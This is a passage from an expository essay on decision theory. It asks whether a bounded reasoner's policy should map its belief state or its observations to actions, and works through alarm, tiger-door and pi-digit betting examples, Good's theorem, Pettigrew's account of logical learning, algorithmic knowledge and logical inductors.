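# Policies that map an agent's whole belief state to an action when its reasoning is bounded

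## Observations, beliefs and policies when reasoning is unlimited

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. Much of the subject concerns single choices, but it is often useful to decide in advance what to do in every situation that might come up. A rule that specifies this is called a policy. Examples include a hospital's triage protocol and a chess program, which has a reply to any position.

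A policy usually assigns an action to each observation the agent might make, but it can instead assign one to each belief state the agent might be in. For an agent with unlimited power to reason, the choice between the two is a matter of convenience, and textbooks switch between them without much comment.

### The vocabulary

An *action* is anything the agent can do at a moment of choice. An *observation* is a piece of data the agent receives from its environment, such as a reading on a dial or a knock at the door. Conclusions the agent works out for itself are not observations. The agent's *history* is the sequence of its observations and actions up to a given moment.

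A *degree of belief*, or credence, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident the agent is in a proposition. The agent's *belief state* is the full list of its beliefs at a given moment, with their credences. *Utility* is a number that measures how good the agent considers an outcome, and the *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that it will follow. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* describes the orthodox agent as one whose credences obey the probability calculus, who chooses an act with the highest expected utility, and who revises its credences by conditionalizing on what it senses. To conditionalize on some evidence E is to replace the old credence in a hypothesis H with the old credence in H and E together, divided by the old credence in E. Bayes' rule is the same operation in a form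 that is easier to compute: P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

An *observation policy* is a function from observations, or from whole histories, to actions. A *belief policy* is a function from belief states to actions. An agent can choose what to do by *action selection* or by *policy selection*. In action selection, it waits until the moment of choice and takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs. In policy selection, it compares whole policies by their expected results, typically before it has made any observations, and then follows the best one.

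### A machine and an alarm

Suppose a machine is faulty with probability 0.2. An alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if the machine is faulty and with probability 0.1 if it is not. Repair costs 3, and an unrepaired fault costs 10. The agent hears whether the alarm sounds, then decides whether to repair the machine. Minimizing expected cost here is the same as maximizing expected utility.

Repair costs 3, and leaving the machine alone costs 10p on average, where p is the probability of a fault, so the agent repairs whenever p is above 0.3. The probability of an alarm with a fault is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of an alarm without a fault is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The alarm therefore sounds 26% of the time, and when it does, the probability of a fault is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. Leaving the machine alone would then cost about 6.9 on average, so the agent repairs it. If the alarm stays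 silent, the probability of a fault is 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03. Leaving the machine alone then costs only about 0.27 on average, so the agent does not repair it.

In policy selection, the agent can score every observation policy before it observes anything. With two possible observations and two actions, there are four such policies.

| Observation policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Always repair | 3.00 |
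| Never repair | 2.00 |
| Repair only after an alarm | 0.98 |
| Repair only after silence | 4.02 |

The third figure is the sum of 0.78 from paying for a repair 26% of the time and 0.20 from missing a fault 2% of the time. It is the lowest, and its policy gives the same actions as action selection.

The two methods agree whatever the numbers are, because the expected cost of a policy is a sum with one term for each observation. Each term is the probability of that observation multiplied by the expected cost, given that observation, of the action the policy assigns to it. The term for the alarm does not depend on the action for silence, so the agent can minimise the total by minimising each term separately, which is what action selection does. This requires that the consequences of repairing after an alarm not depend on what the agent would have done after silence. The machine example meets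 this condition. If somebody else could predict the agent's whole policy and respond to it, the terms would no longer be separate and the two methods could disagree.

The belief policy is even shorter. The only belief that matters is the probability of a fault, so the agent repairs the machine if that probability is above 0.3 and otherwise leaves it alone. The probability is 0.69 after an alarm and 0.03 after silence, so the agent repairs the machine only after an alarm, as it does under the best observation policy. The belief policy also specifies actions for probabilities such as 0.5, but this alarm never produces them, so a threshold of 0.1 or 0.6 would lead to the same behaviour in this problem.

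### Why the two kinds of policy agree

The agent starts with a fixed prior and changes its credences only by Bayes' rule, so its belief state after a history h is the prior conditionalized on h, written b(h). A belief policy assigns an action to each b(h). Because h determines b(h), the policy also assigns an action to each h, so every belief policy can be rewritten as an observation policy.

Whether the converse holds depends on how much the belief state includes. Suppose the agent takes a second reading from the alarm, with the same error rates and independent of the first given the machine's condition. Two alarms raise the probability of a fault to about 0.95, and two silences lower it to about 0.003. An alarm and a silence, in either order, return it to its starting value of 0.2. If the belief state includes everything the agent believes, the two mixed histories still leave the agent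 in different states, because it remembers which reading came first. (An agent that only ever conditionalizes never forgets, since its credence in anything it has learned stays at 1.) Each distinguishable history then has its own belief state, so every observation policy has an equivalent policy defined over beliefs.

If the belief state holds only the probability of a fault, the two mixed histories produce the same belief state. An observation policy such as "do whatever the latest reading suggests" then can't be expressed as a policy over beliefs, because it treats the two histories differently. The agent loses nothing by giving up such policies, because both histories give a fault probability of 0.2, at which repair costs 3 and leaving the machine alone costs 2 on average. Whether or not the belief state distinguishes the two histories, a policy over beliefs has no advantage over a policy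 over histories for this agent.

All of this tacitly assumes that the agent not only has a prior and a rule for changing it, but actually holds the beliefs that the prior and the history imply, however long it would take anyone to work them out. Philosophers call this idealisation *logical omniscience*, meaning that the agent believes every logical consequence of what it believes. According to *Bounded Rationality*, anything the agent's evidence entails automatically has credence 1, so the agent has no need to calculate anything. The requirement also applies to premises the agent is slightly unsure of. If C follows from A and B together, and the agent's credence in each of A and B is above 0.99, then its credence in C must be above 0.98, because C can be false only if A or B is false, and each of those has a probability below 0.01. This holds even if deriving C from A and B would take a human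 mathematician a year.

The omniscient agent therefore knows what its data imply as soon as it receives them, so it learns nothing by thinking between observations.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent with unlimited reasoning, called Alexei, who is playing a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, which is an empirical question, but he always knows how a given deterministic game would respond to a given series of button presses, which is a logical one. The paper models Alexei formally as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an agent that spreads its credence over all computable environments and acts to maximize expected reward. Each of AIXI's actions is a function of all its previous actions, observations and rewards. Such an agent therefore needs only an observation policy over histories.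 AIXI is uncomputable, so no actual machine could run it.

### Belief states in problems with a hidden state

The most developed theory of belief policies comes from work in operations research and artificial intelligence on the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The environment is always in one of a set of states, but the agent cannot see which one. When the agent acts, it receives a reward and the environment moves to a new state. Both the reward and the probability of each new state depend on the current state and the action. The agent then receives an observation whose probability depends on the action and the new state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the past affects the future only through the present state.

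A single observation may say little about the hidden state, so it looks as though the agent must consult its entire history at every step. It need not. Zhang and Zhang (2011), in *Restricted Value Iteration*, set out the standard result, which they credit to work by Åström in 1965: a probability distribution over the hidden states summarises everything that past observations and actions have to offer about the current state. In this literature "belief state" means that distribution alone, a much smaller object than the full list of what an agent believes. The agent can also keep it up to date without going back over the history. If the current distribution is b, and the agent takes action a and observes z, then the new probability of state s′ is

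b′(s′) = Σₛ P(z, s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(z | b, a).

The numerator sums the probability of moving from s to s′ and producing z over all the states s the environment might have been in. The denominator, the overall probability of observing z, makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The alarm calculation above is the simplest case, with two states that never change.

The MIT lecture slides *Discrete partially observable domains* (2025) state as a theorem that, given the current probability distribution over states, future states and observations are independent of past actions and observations. An agent that knows this distribution can discard its history without losing anything relevant to its choice, so the slides describe a policy as a mapping from belief states to actions. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic for the history.

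In one example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, with even odds. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. The agent's observations depend partly on its actions, so a policy has to specify when to gather information as well as when to act on it. A policy can be written as a tree, with an action at the root, a branch for each possible observation, and a further action at the end of each branch. To select a policy from the initial belief state, the agent calculates each tree's expected reward in each hidden state and averages these rewards, weighted by its initial probabilities for the states.

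Suppose the agent has two steps and the game ends once it opens a door. "Listen, then open the door away from the growl" has an expected value of −1 + 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −7.5, while "listen twice and open nothing" has a value of −2. The first tree is worse because it commits the agent to opening a door after a single growl. Choosing the best action at the second step also leads the agent to listen again, because one growl brings its confidence about the tiger's position to 0.85, and opening a door is better than listening only above 0.9.

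The choice between the two forms of policy is then a matter of computation. The textbook section *Partially Observable Decision Processes* presents them side by side. A policy over histories has a size exponential in the length of the history, which may be unlimited. A policy over belief states avoids this, but with n hidden states the possible distributions fill a continuous space of n − 1 dimensions, so no table can list them all. Belief states are still manageable because the value of any fixed plan is a linear function of the probabilities. For a limited number of steps, the value of acting optimally is therefore the upper edge of a finite set of straight lines (or, with more states, planes). In the tiger problem with one step to go, there are three lines, one for each action, which cross along the upper edge at probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9.

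### The bet on a digit of π

In these examples, the agent was unsure only about how the world happens to be, such as whether the machine has a fault or where the tiger is. An agent can also be unsure about a mathematical fact. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π and observes that most people would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about one in ten. This answer is sensible but odd. Nobody has proved that the digits of π occur equally often in the long run, and a proof would not settle the matter, since the question is about one particular digit and nothing about it is random.

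The standard theory counts the sensible answer, a credence of one in ten, as a mistake. The digit follows from the definition of π, so it is the same in every possible situation, and any credences that obey the probability calculus must give the correct value probability 1 and the other nine probability 0. A ticket that pays 10 if the digit is a 7 is worth 1 to someone with credence one in ten. A logically omniscient agent would value it at either 10 or nothing, and no observation would change that valuation.

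The puzzle is older than Yuan's post, which introduces logical inductors, a recent family of algorithms for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of personal probability is one of the foundations of the standard picture, raised it as a problem for his own theory in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Someone who has to bet money on a remote digit of π could comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, which would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. For the ticket above, a computation that costs 20 can never recover its cost. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking, or would that entail paradox?"

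The philosopher Ian Hacking replied in the same year that the difficulty arises wherever one thing follows logically from another, not just with π or in mathematics. He proposed weakening the axioms so that a person must be certain of a logical truth only when they know it to be one. Another statistician, I. J. Good, was writing in those years about what he called evolving probabilities, which change as a person thinks, without new evidence. Some philosophers still defend logical omniscience as the standard for an ideally rational agent and treat human departures from it as failures.

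The failures are easy to produce. *Bounded Rationality* describes an offer of £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. The factors, 181 and 457, follow from arithmetic that any numerate adult accepts, but hardly anyone would be confident of them in the time. Chess is a larger example. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each side can force a draw. Two omniscient players who cared only about the result would know which of these is true, so before the first move they would agree to a draw or one would resign.

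This kind of uncertainty, about facts that calculation alone would settle, is *computational uncertainty*. Many authors, including Yuan, call it logical uncertainty. It arises from *bounded inference*, which is reasoning that stops before the agent has drawn all the consequences of what it knows. The person with ten seconds to factor 82,717 is a bounded reasoner, and so is every chess player. For such agents, we can no longer assume that the history determines the beliefs.

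## Testing whether observations still fix what the agent believes

If the history does not determine the agent's beliefs, a policy that takes only the history as input may leave out something the choice should depend on. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) encounter this problem in *Understanding Trust* while asking when an agent would not want to modify its own way of deciding. They point out that an agent's beliefs change as it thinks for longer, and that its observations can't account for the change. They therefore replace observations with the agent's full list of beliefs as the policy's input: "A policy is now a function from full belief states to actions."

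Their case for the change takes only a few sentences. Spelled out as an argument, it runs as follows:

1. A policy must distinguish all the conditions on which the choice should depend.
2. Bounded agents with the same observations can hold different beliefs, because they calculated for different lengths of time or in a different order.
3. The right choice can depend on that difference in beliefs.
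4. So observations are too coarse an input for a bounded agent's policy.

A policy must distinguish the relevant conditions because it is a function, which gives the same action whenever it receives the same input. If two situations call for different actions but provide the same input, the policy gets at least one of them wrong. The claims about beliefs need more support.

### Same observations, different beliefs

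Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year logic student who has to find out whether the formula (((p → q) → p) → p) is true whatever p and q stand for. The student, who has just learned to draw up truth tables, makes one with four rows, one for each way p and q can be true or false. The student may reasonably be unsure at the start, and grows more confident as each row comes out true, without receiving any new information from outside. If the bell rings when the student has filled in two rows and a faster classmate has filled in all four, they leave with different credences, although both read the same question.

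The order of calculation can matter too. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program, searches for a proof of what each choice would bring, and acts on the first one it finds. The obvious proof shows that the $5 bill brings $5 and the $10 bill brings $10. But there can also be a proof that the $5 bill brings $5 and the $10 bill brings nothing. An agent that finds this proof first takes the $5. The statement "the agent takes the $10" is then false, and in standard logic a false statement implies anything, including that the agent ends up with nothing. The reasoning is circular, but Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, shows that such proofs exist for some agents of this kind.

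An agent that reaches the obvious proof first takes the $10, and one that reaches the circular proof first takes the $5. So the order in which an agent reasons can change what it believes and does, even when its observations are the same. This doesn't show that the choice *should* depend on the order, since the $10 is better for both agents. To show that, we need a case in which different beliefs call for different actions.

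### A bet on parity

Someone offers an agent a bet on whether a distant digit of π is even or odd. The agent can bet on even, bet on odd, or decline. It gains 10 if it bets correctly and loses 10 if it bets wrongly. Its credence that the digit is even starts at 0.5. It begins to calculate the digit, with credence 0.6 that it will finish before it has to answer. We assume that a finished calculation is always right, and that whether the digit is even or odd doesn't affect how long the calculation takes.

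The offer is the agent's only observation, so an observation policy here is a fixed response to the offer. A belief policy can respond differently to three belief states: certainty that the digit is even, certainty that it is odd, and the original 50/50 credence. The agent initially assigns these states probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

| Policy | Result even (0.3) | Result odd (0.3) | No result (0.4) | Expected value |
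|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet even | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always bet odd | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on the result if there is one, else decline | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Tossing a coin to choose among the fixed responses is also worth 0. The last policy would keep its advantage even if some finished calculations were wrong. If nine in ten were right, a bet on the result would gain 8 on average, and the policy would be worth 4.8.

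The bet also suggests a test for anyone specifying a policy, which is whether, for each history, a single action is best in every belief state the agent might be in. In the alarm example, the agent should repair the machine whenever the probability of a fault is above 0.3. Suppose that after an alarm the agent can only estimate this probability, and that further calculation could move its estimate anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8. Its beliefs can then vary while its observations stay the same, but it should repair in every case, so an observation policy works as well as one based on beliefs. If the estimate could fall to 0.2, the best action would depend on the estimate, and an observation policy would be too coarse.

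### Why a choice made after thinking is worth more

The result holds well beyond bets on π. Let x stand for what the agent will have worked out by the time it acts, let y be an action, and let f(x, y) be the expected utility of y given x. Write E for the average over the possible values of x, weighted by the agent's credences before it starts to think. Then

max_y E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max_y f(x, y)].

On the left, the agent chooses one action before it knows x. On the right, it learns x and then picks the best action. The inequality holds because, for every x, the best action given x is at least as good as any fixed action, including the best fixed one, so it is also at least as good on average. The two sides are equal only if a single action is best for every x with positive probability. In the parity bet, the left side is 0 and the right side is 6.

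The agent can close the gap without giving up planning in advance, as long as its plan can depend on x:

E[max_y f(x, y)] = max_g E[f(x, g(x))].

Here g can be any function from values of x to actions, and the best g assigns to each x an action that is best given x. If x is the agent's belief state, g is a belief policy.

This equality assumes that the probability of each value of x does not depend on which g the agent adopts. Here too, someone who predicts the agent's policy can make this assumption false, and thinking for longer can then leave the agent worse off. The inequality also leaves out the loss from spending time and computation on thinking, which the agent would have to subtract from the right-hand side.

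In 1967, I. J. Good published a theorem about the value of free information, which Pettigrew applies to logical learning. Suppose an agent will choose between some options on Wednesday, and on Tuesday it can get free information and update its credences by conditionalizing. On Monday, it must expect to do at least as well on Wednesday with the information as without it, and to do better if it gives a positive probability to learning something that would change which options are best. The theorem doesn't require the information to come from the environment, so it can come from a truth table as well as from a newspaper.

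It does require the agent to have credences about what the truth table will show, and a logically omniscient agent has no such uncertainty. Pettigrew allows for this uncertainty by developing Hacking's proposal that people need to be certain only of the logical truths they know. A world is *personally possible* for someone at a given time if nothing they have experienced or reasoned out has yet ruled it out. Calculation and observation then both teach the agent by removing worlds from the set of personally possible ones. Before the agent has calculated the digit of π, this set includes worlds in which the digit is even and others in which it is odd, although all the worlds in one of these groups are logically impossible.

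### The objection from determinism

Suppose the agent is a deterministic computer program. Its code and observations then fix every step of its reasoning, and therefore its beliefs. If the time available varies, we can add a clock reading to its observations. Two programs that search for proofs in different orders have different code, so they are different agents, and we could write a separate policy for each. For each agent, the history h determines a single belief state b(h), just as it does for the omniscient agent, so we can again rewrite any belief policy as an observation policy.

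The parity bet seems to strengthen this objection. If the digit is even, an outside judge who knows this will value the fixed response "always bet even" at 10, but "bet on the result if there is one, else decline" at only 6, because the calculation has a 40% chance of not finishing. By this judge's valuation, the best policy is an observation policy, and the agent has no reason to calculate anything.

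All of this is correct, but a judge who knew the machine's condition could dismiss its alarm in the same way. If the machine is sound, never repairing it costs 0, while repairing it only after an alarm costs 0.3 on average because of false alarms. If it is faulty, always repairing it costs 3, while waiting for an alarm costs 3.7. In either case, a fixed response beats the policy that uses the alarm. The alarm is still useful because the person who writes the maintenance policy does not know the machine's condition.

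The objector can answer that the cases differ, because the agent's history leaves open whether the machine is faulty, while the agent's code and history together determine what it will calculate. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone who has to choose between policies before the calculation is done. The function b(h) exists, but they can't work out its value without doing much the same calculation themselves. One of the three fixed responses to the bet is worth 10, but they would have to know the digit to pick it out. Using the clock doesn't help either, since by the agent's initial credences every policy that takes only the offer and the clock as input is worth 0, including "bet even if there were more than five seconds to think".

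The argument for replacing observations therefore depends on the evaluator. Observations are too coarse for an evaluator with bounded reasoning, but they would still be enough for one with unlimited reasoning who also knew the agent's code.

Pettigrew argues that the bounded evaluator is the right one to ask, because a choice is irrational only if some alternative is better in every world that is personally possible for the person who makes it. Under weaker conditions, we would call people irrational when a better-informed judge can see that another option is better but they cannot. If a choice were irrational whenever another option is in fact better, everyone who loses a sensible bet would be irrational. If the other option must be better in every metaphysically possible world, we excuse the unlucky gambler but condemn someone who has never learned that Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture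 were the same man, because no metaphysically possible world contains one without the other. Even if we consider all the logically possible worlds, we still condemn someone who has not yet reasoned far enough to rule out there being only finitely many primes.

The same account explains why the omniscient agent seemed a reasonable ideal. If reasoning uses none of an agent's resources, Good's theorem implies that the agent should acquire all the logical knowledge it can, so Pettigrew accepts logical omniscience as a requirement on agents with no limits of computation or storage. Demski and Garrabrant add a reason not to use the judge's point of view for any other agent. Someone who looks at a decision problem from outside has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and can try different agents in the same position. An agent inside the problem can't observe in this way how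 the world depends on it.

A drawback of using a bounded evaluator is that it can count impossible results toward the expected value. If the digit is even, a reliable calculation can't end with the result "odd". The belief policy still has an entry for that result, which the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.3, and it contributes 3 of the 6 units of expected value. If the program is deterministic and its deadline is known, only one of the three belief states in the table is logically possible. The evaluator has to include the other two because it can't determine which two are impossible.

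In the parity bet the impossible entries cause no trouble, because the terms of the bet specify what each choice would pay if the digit were odd. Other impossible suppositions are harder to work with. If a calculation showed 82,717, which is 181 × 457, to be prime, it is unclear how much of the rest of arithmetic we should hold fixed. The five-and-ten agent makes its mistake with such a supposition, when it derives an absurd result from the false statement that it takes the $10. Conditional probability has a related problem when an agent knows its own code and all the code's logical consequences. The agent then knows which action it will take, so every other action has probability 0, and calculating the expected utility of one of these means dividing 0 by 0. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that we sometimes need to reason about logically impossible "possibilities", and that this rules out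 most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning.

Pettigrew requires only that each personally possible world make every proposition the agent has a credence in either true or false. He takes no position on what impossible worlds are. This requirement is enough to define the expected value of a belief policy, but it doesn't determine how much credence each impossible world should get.

### Counting calculations as observations

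A smaller repair would keep the observation policy but count the result of each calculation the agent finishes as another observation, alongside dial readings and knocks at the door. Demski and colleagues use a similar convention before they turn to computational uncertainty, treating any memory that the agent carries forward as part of its observation.

This repair is enough for the parity bet. The inputs become "offer, result even", "offer, result odd" and "offer, no result", and the best policy over them is worth 6. The repair also keeps most of the standard theory, since the agent can conditionalize on the result of a calculation as it would on a dial reading.

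Partial results are harder to treat as observations. The logic student who has filled in three of the four rows does not yet know whether the formula is always true, but has good reason to be more confident that it is. We could count each row as a separate calculation, but by the same reasoning we could count each step within a row, and for a computer each processor operation, until the "observations" were a complete record of the computation.

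Even a complete record of results would not determine what the agent believes. Suppose two students have both written "true" in all four rows of a formula's truth table, but only one has noticed that this makes the formula a logical truth. Their results are identical, but they would bet differently on the formula. We could add "noticed what the table implies" to the list of results, but then the agent might fail to draw some consequence of the longer list. Demski and colleagues argue more generally that a set of known propositions no longer summarises what an agent knows when its reasoning is bounded, because its knowledge also includes the details of the inferences it has made from them.

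A single piece of reasoning can also shift many beliefs at once without corresponding to any statement the agent had an opinion about. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who has credences in the statements A, B and "A or B", and is drawing up a truth table that will show whether A and B are both true.

| | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| After learning that both are true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
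| After learning that they are not both true | 1/10 | 3/5 | 7/10 |

"Not both" is not on this person's list, so they have no prior credence in it and can't conditionalize on it in the ordinary way. We can still make sense of the change by assigning weights to the worlds that are possible for them: 2/12 for both being true, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. These weights add up to the credences in the first row. If we remove the world in which both are true and rescale the others, we get the credences in the last row. This technique, called *superconditioning*, treats a change of belief as conditionalization in a richer space of possibilities than the agent's own list.

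Pettigrew argues that putting "A and B" on the person's list from the start would create a new gap. A bounded agent may not yet have grasped how the compound statement relates to its parts. Until it does, it has personally possible worlds in which A and B are both true but "A and B" is false. When it rules these worlds out, it learns something else that has no entry on the list.

The repair works least well for estimates of the value of actions. A chess player who has thought for ten minutes may put the chance of winning at 0.55 after a knight move and 0.50 after a bishop move, and ten more minutes of thought may reverse the order. The player has proved nothing about either move, and the choice depends on two numbers that summarise a search nobody could complete. We can enter "the estimate for the knight move is now 0.55" as an observation, but this only reports one of the player's beliefs.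 The player also could not plan a response to every such estimate in advance, because comparing the possible responses would produce further estimates that the plan did not cover.

We could save the repair by broadening "observation" to cover every change of belief. Abram Demski's essay *coherent care* notes that superconditioning can represent practically any update as a Bayesian one in a larger space, provided only that no probability rises from zero. Bounded reasoners sometimes break that condition. A person who makes an error in a long multiplication may be certain of the wrong answer until they find the error. Logical inductors can also retreat from complete confidence, though Demski and colleagues add that the inductors can't keep making such mistakes in any pattern an efficient program could detect.

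An appendix to *Understanding Trust* sets out a version of this wider repair by the researcher Sam Eisenstat. A logical inductor revises its whole list of probabilities each day, and these revisions do not follow Bayes' rule. Eisenstat's modified version also has probabilities for statements of the form "tomorrow's list of probabilities will be Q". Conditional on such a statement, today's probability for any sentence φ must equal the one that Q assigns to it. Today's probability is then an average of the probabilities the agent might have tomorrow:

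P_today(φ) = Σ_Q P_today(tomorrow's list is Q) × Q(φ).

The parity bet satisfies this equation. The agent's initial credence that the digit is even is 0.5, and its possible later credences average to 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Eisenstat's construction is unfinished. An agent could satisfy the equation by being certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's, and it would then have given probability zero to any change that did occur. Demski and colleagues consider this unsatisfying, and say that the proposal leaves room for further constraints. Even so, the proposal shows that the wider repair leads to belief policies, because the observation an agent gets from thinking is the complete list of its new beliefs, and a policy over such observations is a belief policy.

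The smaller repair is still the more efficient choice when an agent will run only a few calculations, we can list their possible results in advance, and nothing else it works out could change which action is best. The parity bet meets all three conditions, unlike a game of chess.

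## Deciding what the belief state contains

To define a policy that takes a chess player's beliefs as input, we have to decide what counts as those beliefs. The player's whole belief state could mean a record of every line of play the player has examined, the probabilities the player would give if asked, or the state of every neuron in the player's brain.

At least four kinds of belief state could serve as the policy's input. A *transcript* contains the agent's observations and a record of its calculations. A *belief list* contains sentences, each with the agent's credence in it. The *complete internal state* contains the agent's entire memory, its program and its clock reading. A *merged summary* contains only enough information to determine the right action, so all states with the same right action have the same summary.

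The policy's input must be sufficient for the choice, meaning that situations calling for different actions always produce different inputs. The agent must also be able to condition on the input, because it compares policies in advance by estimating how well each action would turn out given a particular input. This requires the agent to have beliefs about that input. The input must also be finite so that the agent can store it.

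| Input | Sufficient? | Can the agent condition on it? | Finite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Only together with the agent's algorithm | Yes, one result at a time | Yes, but it keeps growing |
| Belief list | Yes, if it covers the right sentences | Yes, if the agent also has beliefs about its own credences | Yes |
| Complete internal state | Yes | Rarely | Yes, for a physical agent |
| Merged summary | Yes, for the current action | Only once the agent knows which action each state calls for | Yes, with one value per action |

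### Beliefs about the bet are not enough

If an agent can choose whether to keep calculating, its belief state must cover more than the facts that determine the payoffs. Those facts were enough for the machine with the alarm, where the agent needed only the probability of a fault.

Suppose the agent faces the parity bet again, with the same stakes of 10 and initial credence of 0.5, but each step of calculation now costs 1.65. A step has a probability of 0.3 of finishing the calculation if the problem is easy, and 0.05 if it is hard. The agent considers the two equally likely, so the first step will finish the calculation with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175. A finished calculation lets the agent win 10, so the step's expected gain is 1.75. This is slightly more than the step costs, so the agent should take it.

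If the step fails, the agent's credence that the problem is easy falls, by Bayes' rule, to (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 0.42. A second step would finish the calculation with probability 0.156, so its expected gain is only 1.56, and the agent should stop and decline the bet. It has no reason to continue in the hope of better odds, because each further failure would make the next step less likely to succeed.

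The agent's belief about the digit is 0.5 both before and after the failed calculation, so a policy that takes only this belief as input must choose the same action both times. If that action is "decline", the policy is worth 0. If it is "calculate", the agent continues until it finishes, which takes an average of 3.3 steps if the problem is easy and 20 if it is hard. The average cost is 19.25 and the prize is 10, so the policy is worth −9.25. A policy that also takes the credence in "this problem is easy" as input can make the agent calculate only while that credence is above 0.46. The agent then calculates once and stops if it fails, which is worth 1.75 − 1.65 = 0.10.

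A belief list must therefore include sentences about the agent's own calculations as well as about the bet. A transcript would also work in this example, because the agent only needs to know how many steps have failed.

### Data and algorithms

The two students had identical truth tables but different beliefs, which showed the weakness of transcripts. In *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed a model that can represent this difference.

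They started from a model they had developed with Ronald Fagin for analysing networks of computers and other groups of agents. At each moment, every agent is in a *local state*, which encodes all the information it has access to. The agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation where the agent is in that local state. Halpern and his co-authors call this *implicit knowledge*. An outside designer could ascribe this knowledge to the agent, and under this definition the agent is logically omniscient.

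One way to represent what an agent can actually use is to split its local state into data and an algorithm. The algorithm takes a sentence and the data as input and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", where "?" means that the agent can't work out whether it knows the sentence. The agent has *algorithmic knowledge* of the sentence if the answer is "Yes".

The agent's state includes its algorithm because being able to run a correct algorithm isn't enough to answer a question. For any single yes-or-no question, either "always answer Yes" or "always answer No" gives the right answer, but an agent that can run both still can't answer the question unless it knows which one to use. The fixed responses to the parity bet were useless for the same reason.

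An expert blackjack player can know more than a novice who has the same information, because the expert uses a better algorithm. In practice the expert may also have better data, from tracking the cards that appeared in earlier rounds. In a more extreme case, two people receive the same encrypted message and both have implicit knowledge of its contents, but only the one with the key can read it. Halpern and colleagues point out that we could count the key as part of either the data or the algorithm, and they leave this choice to whoever builds the model.

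A transcript records data, so it is sufficient only if the belief state also includes the algorithm or the algorithm never changes. In the model, each run of the algorithm must also fit into one time step, so a longer calculation must be split over successive local states. This is useful because a policy can then specify an action for each unfinished stage of the calculation, such as stopping.

In the simplest version of the model, the data are the sentences the agent has deduced so far, and the algorithm only checks whether a sentence is among them. A belief list also assigns each sentence a credence. The agent can be wrong in either version. Halpern and colleagues allow algorithms that sometimes answer "Yes" when a sentence is false, and note that an algorithm can avoid all errors by always answering "?".

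### Sentences rather than possible worlds

Economists and logicians often represent an agent's knowledge as the set of possible worlds it has not ruled out. The agent knows whatever is true in all of them. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) describes an agent that hears the product of two huge prime numbers from an honest source. The product has the same prime factors in every possible world, so on this account the agent knows the factors, even if it has no computer to find them.

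Adding probabilities does not solve the problem. In this framework, a proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. "1 + 1 = 2" and "82,717 = 181 × 457" are both true in every world, so they are the same proposition and must have the same credence. If the belief state is a list of sentences, each has a separate entry, so an agent can be certain of the first and doubt the second.

We could instead add impossible worlds, as Pettigrew does, but we would then need sentences to tell these worlds apart. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a world as any assignment of "true" or "false" to all the sentences of a language, even if the assignment is inconsistent.

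Having the reasoner write down its beliefs explicitly separates what it already knows from what it could infer with more computation. A belief state assigns each sentence a credence, which is a rational number between 0 and 1. Only finitely many credences are nonzero, so the belief state can be written as a finite list of sentences and their credences.

This list does not have to be a coherent probability distribution. For example, if neither a sentence nor its negation is on the list, both have credence 0, whereas coherent credences in the two would add up to 1. Requiring full coherence would also bring back the assumption that the agent is logically omniscient.

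Incoherent credences make it harder to choose an action because they can give the same bet different expected values. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that a digit is even and also credence 0.6 that it is odd. A bet that wins 10 if the digit is even and loses 10 if it is odd is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 according to the first credence, but −2 according to the second. A belief policy can still assign an action to this list of credences, such as declining the bet, because a function can take any list as input. Choosing that action well requires beliefs that give the bet a definite value, but they don't have to be the beliefs on the list.

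### How a logical inductor produces a belief list

Garrabrant and his co-authors treat credences as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false. A credence of 0.5 means the reasoner will buy or sell a share for 50 cents. The reasoner publishes a new list of prices every day, while a separate, slower process proves theorems. By day n, this process might have proved every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The prices should reflect patterns in mathematics well before this process confirms them.

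The test of the prices is whether a *trader* can make money from them. A trader is a rule that sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on current and past prices. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem-proving process proves the sentence, each share is worth $1, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit after it has risked only a fixed amount.

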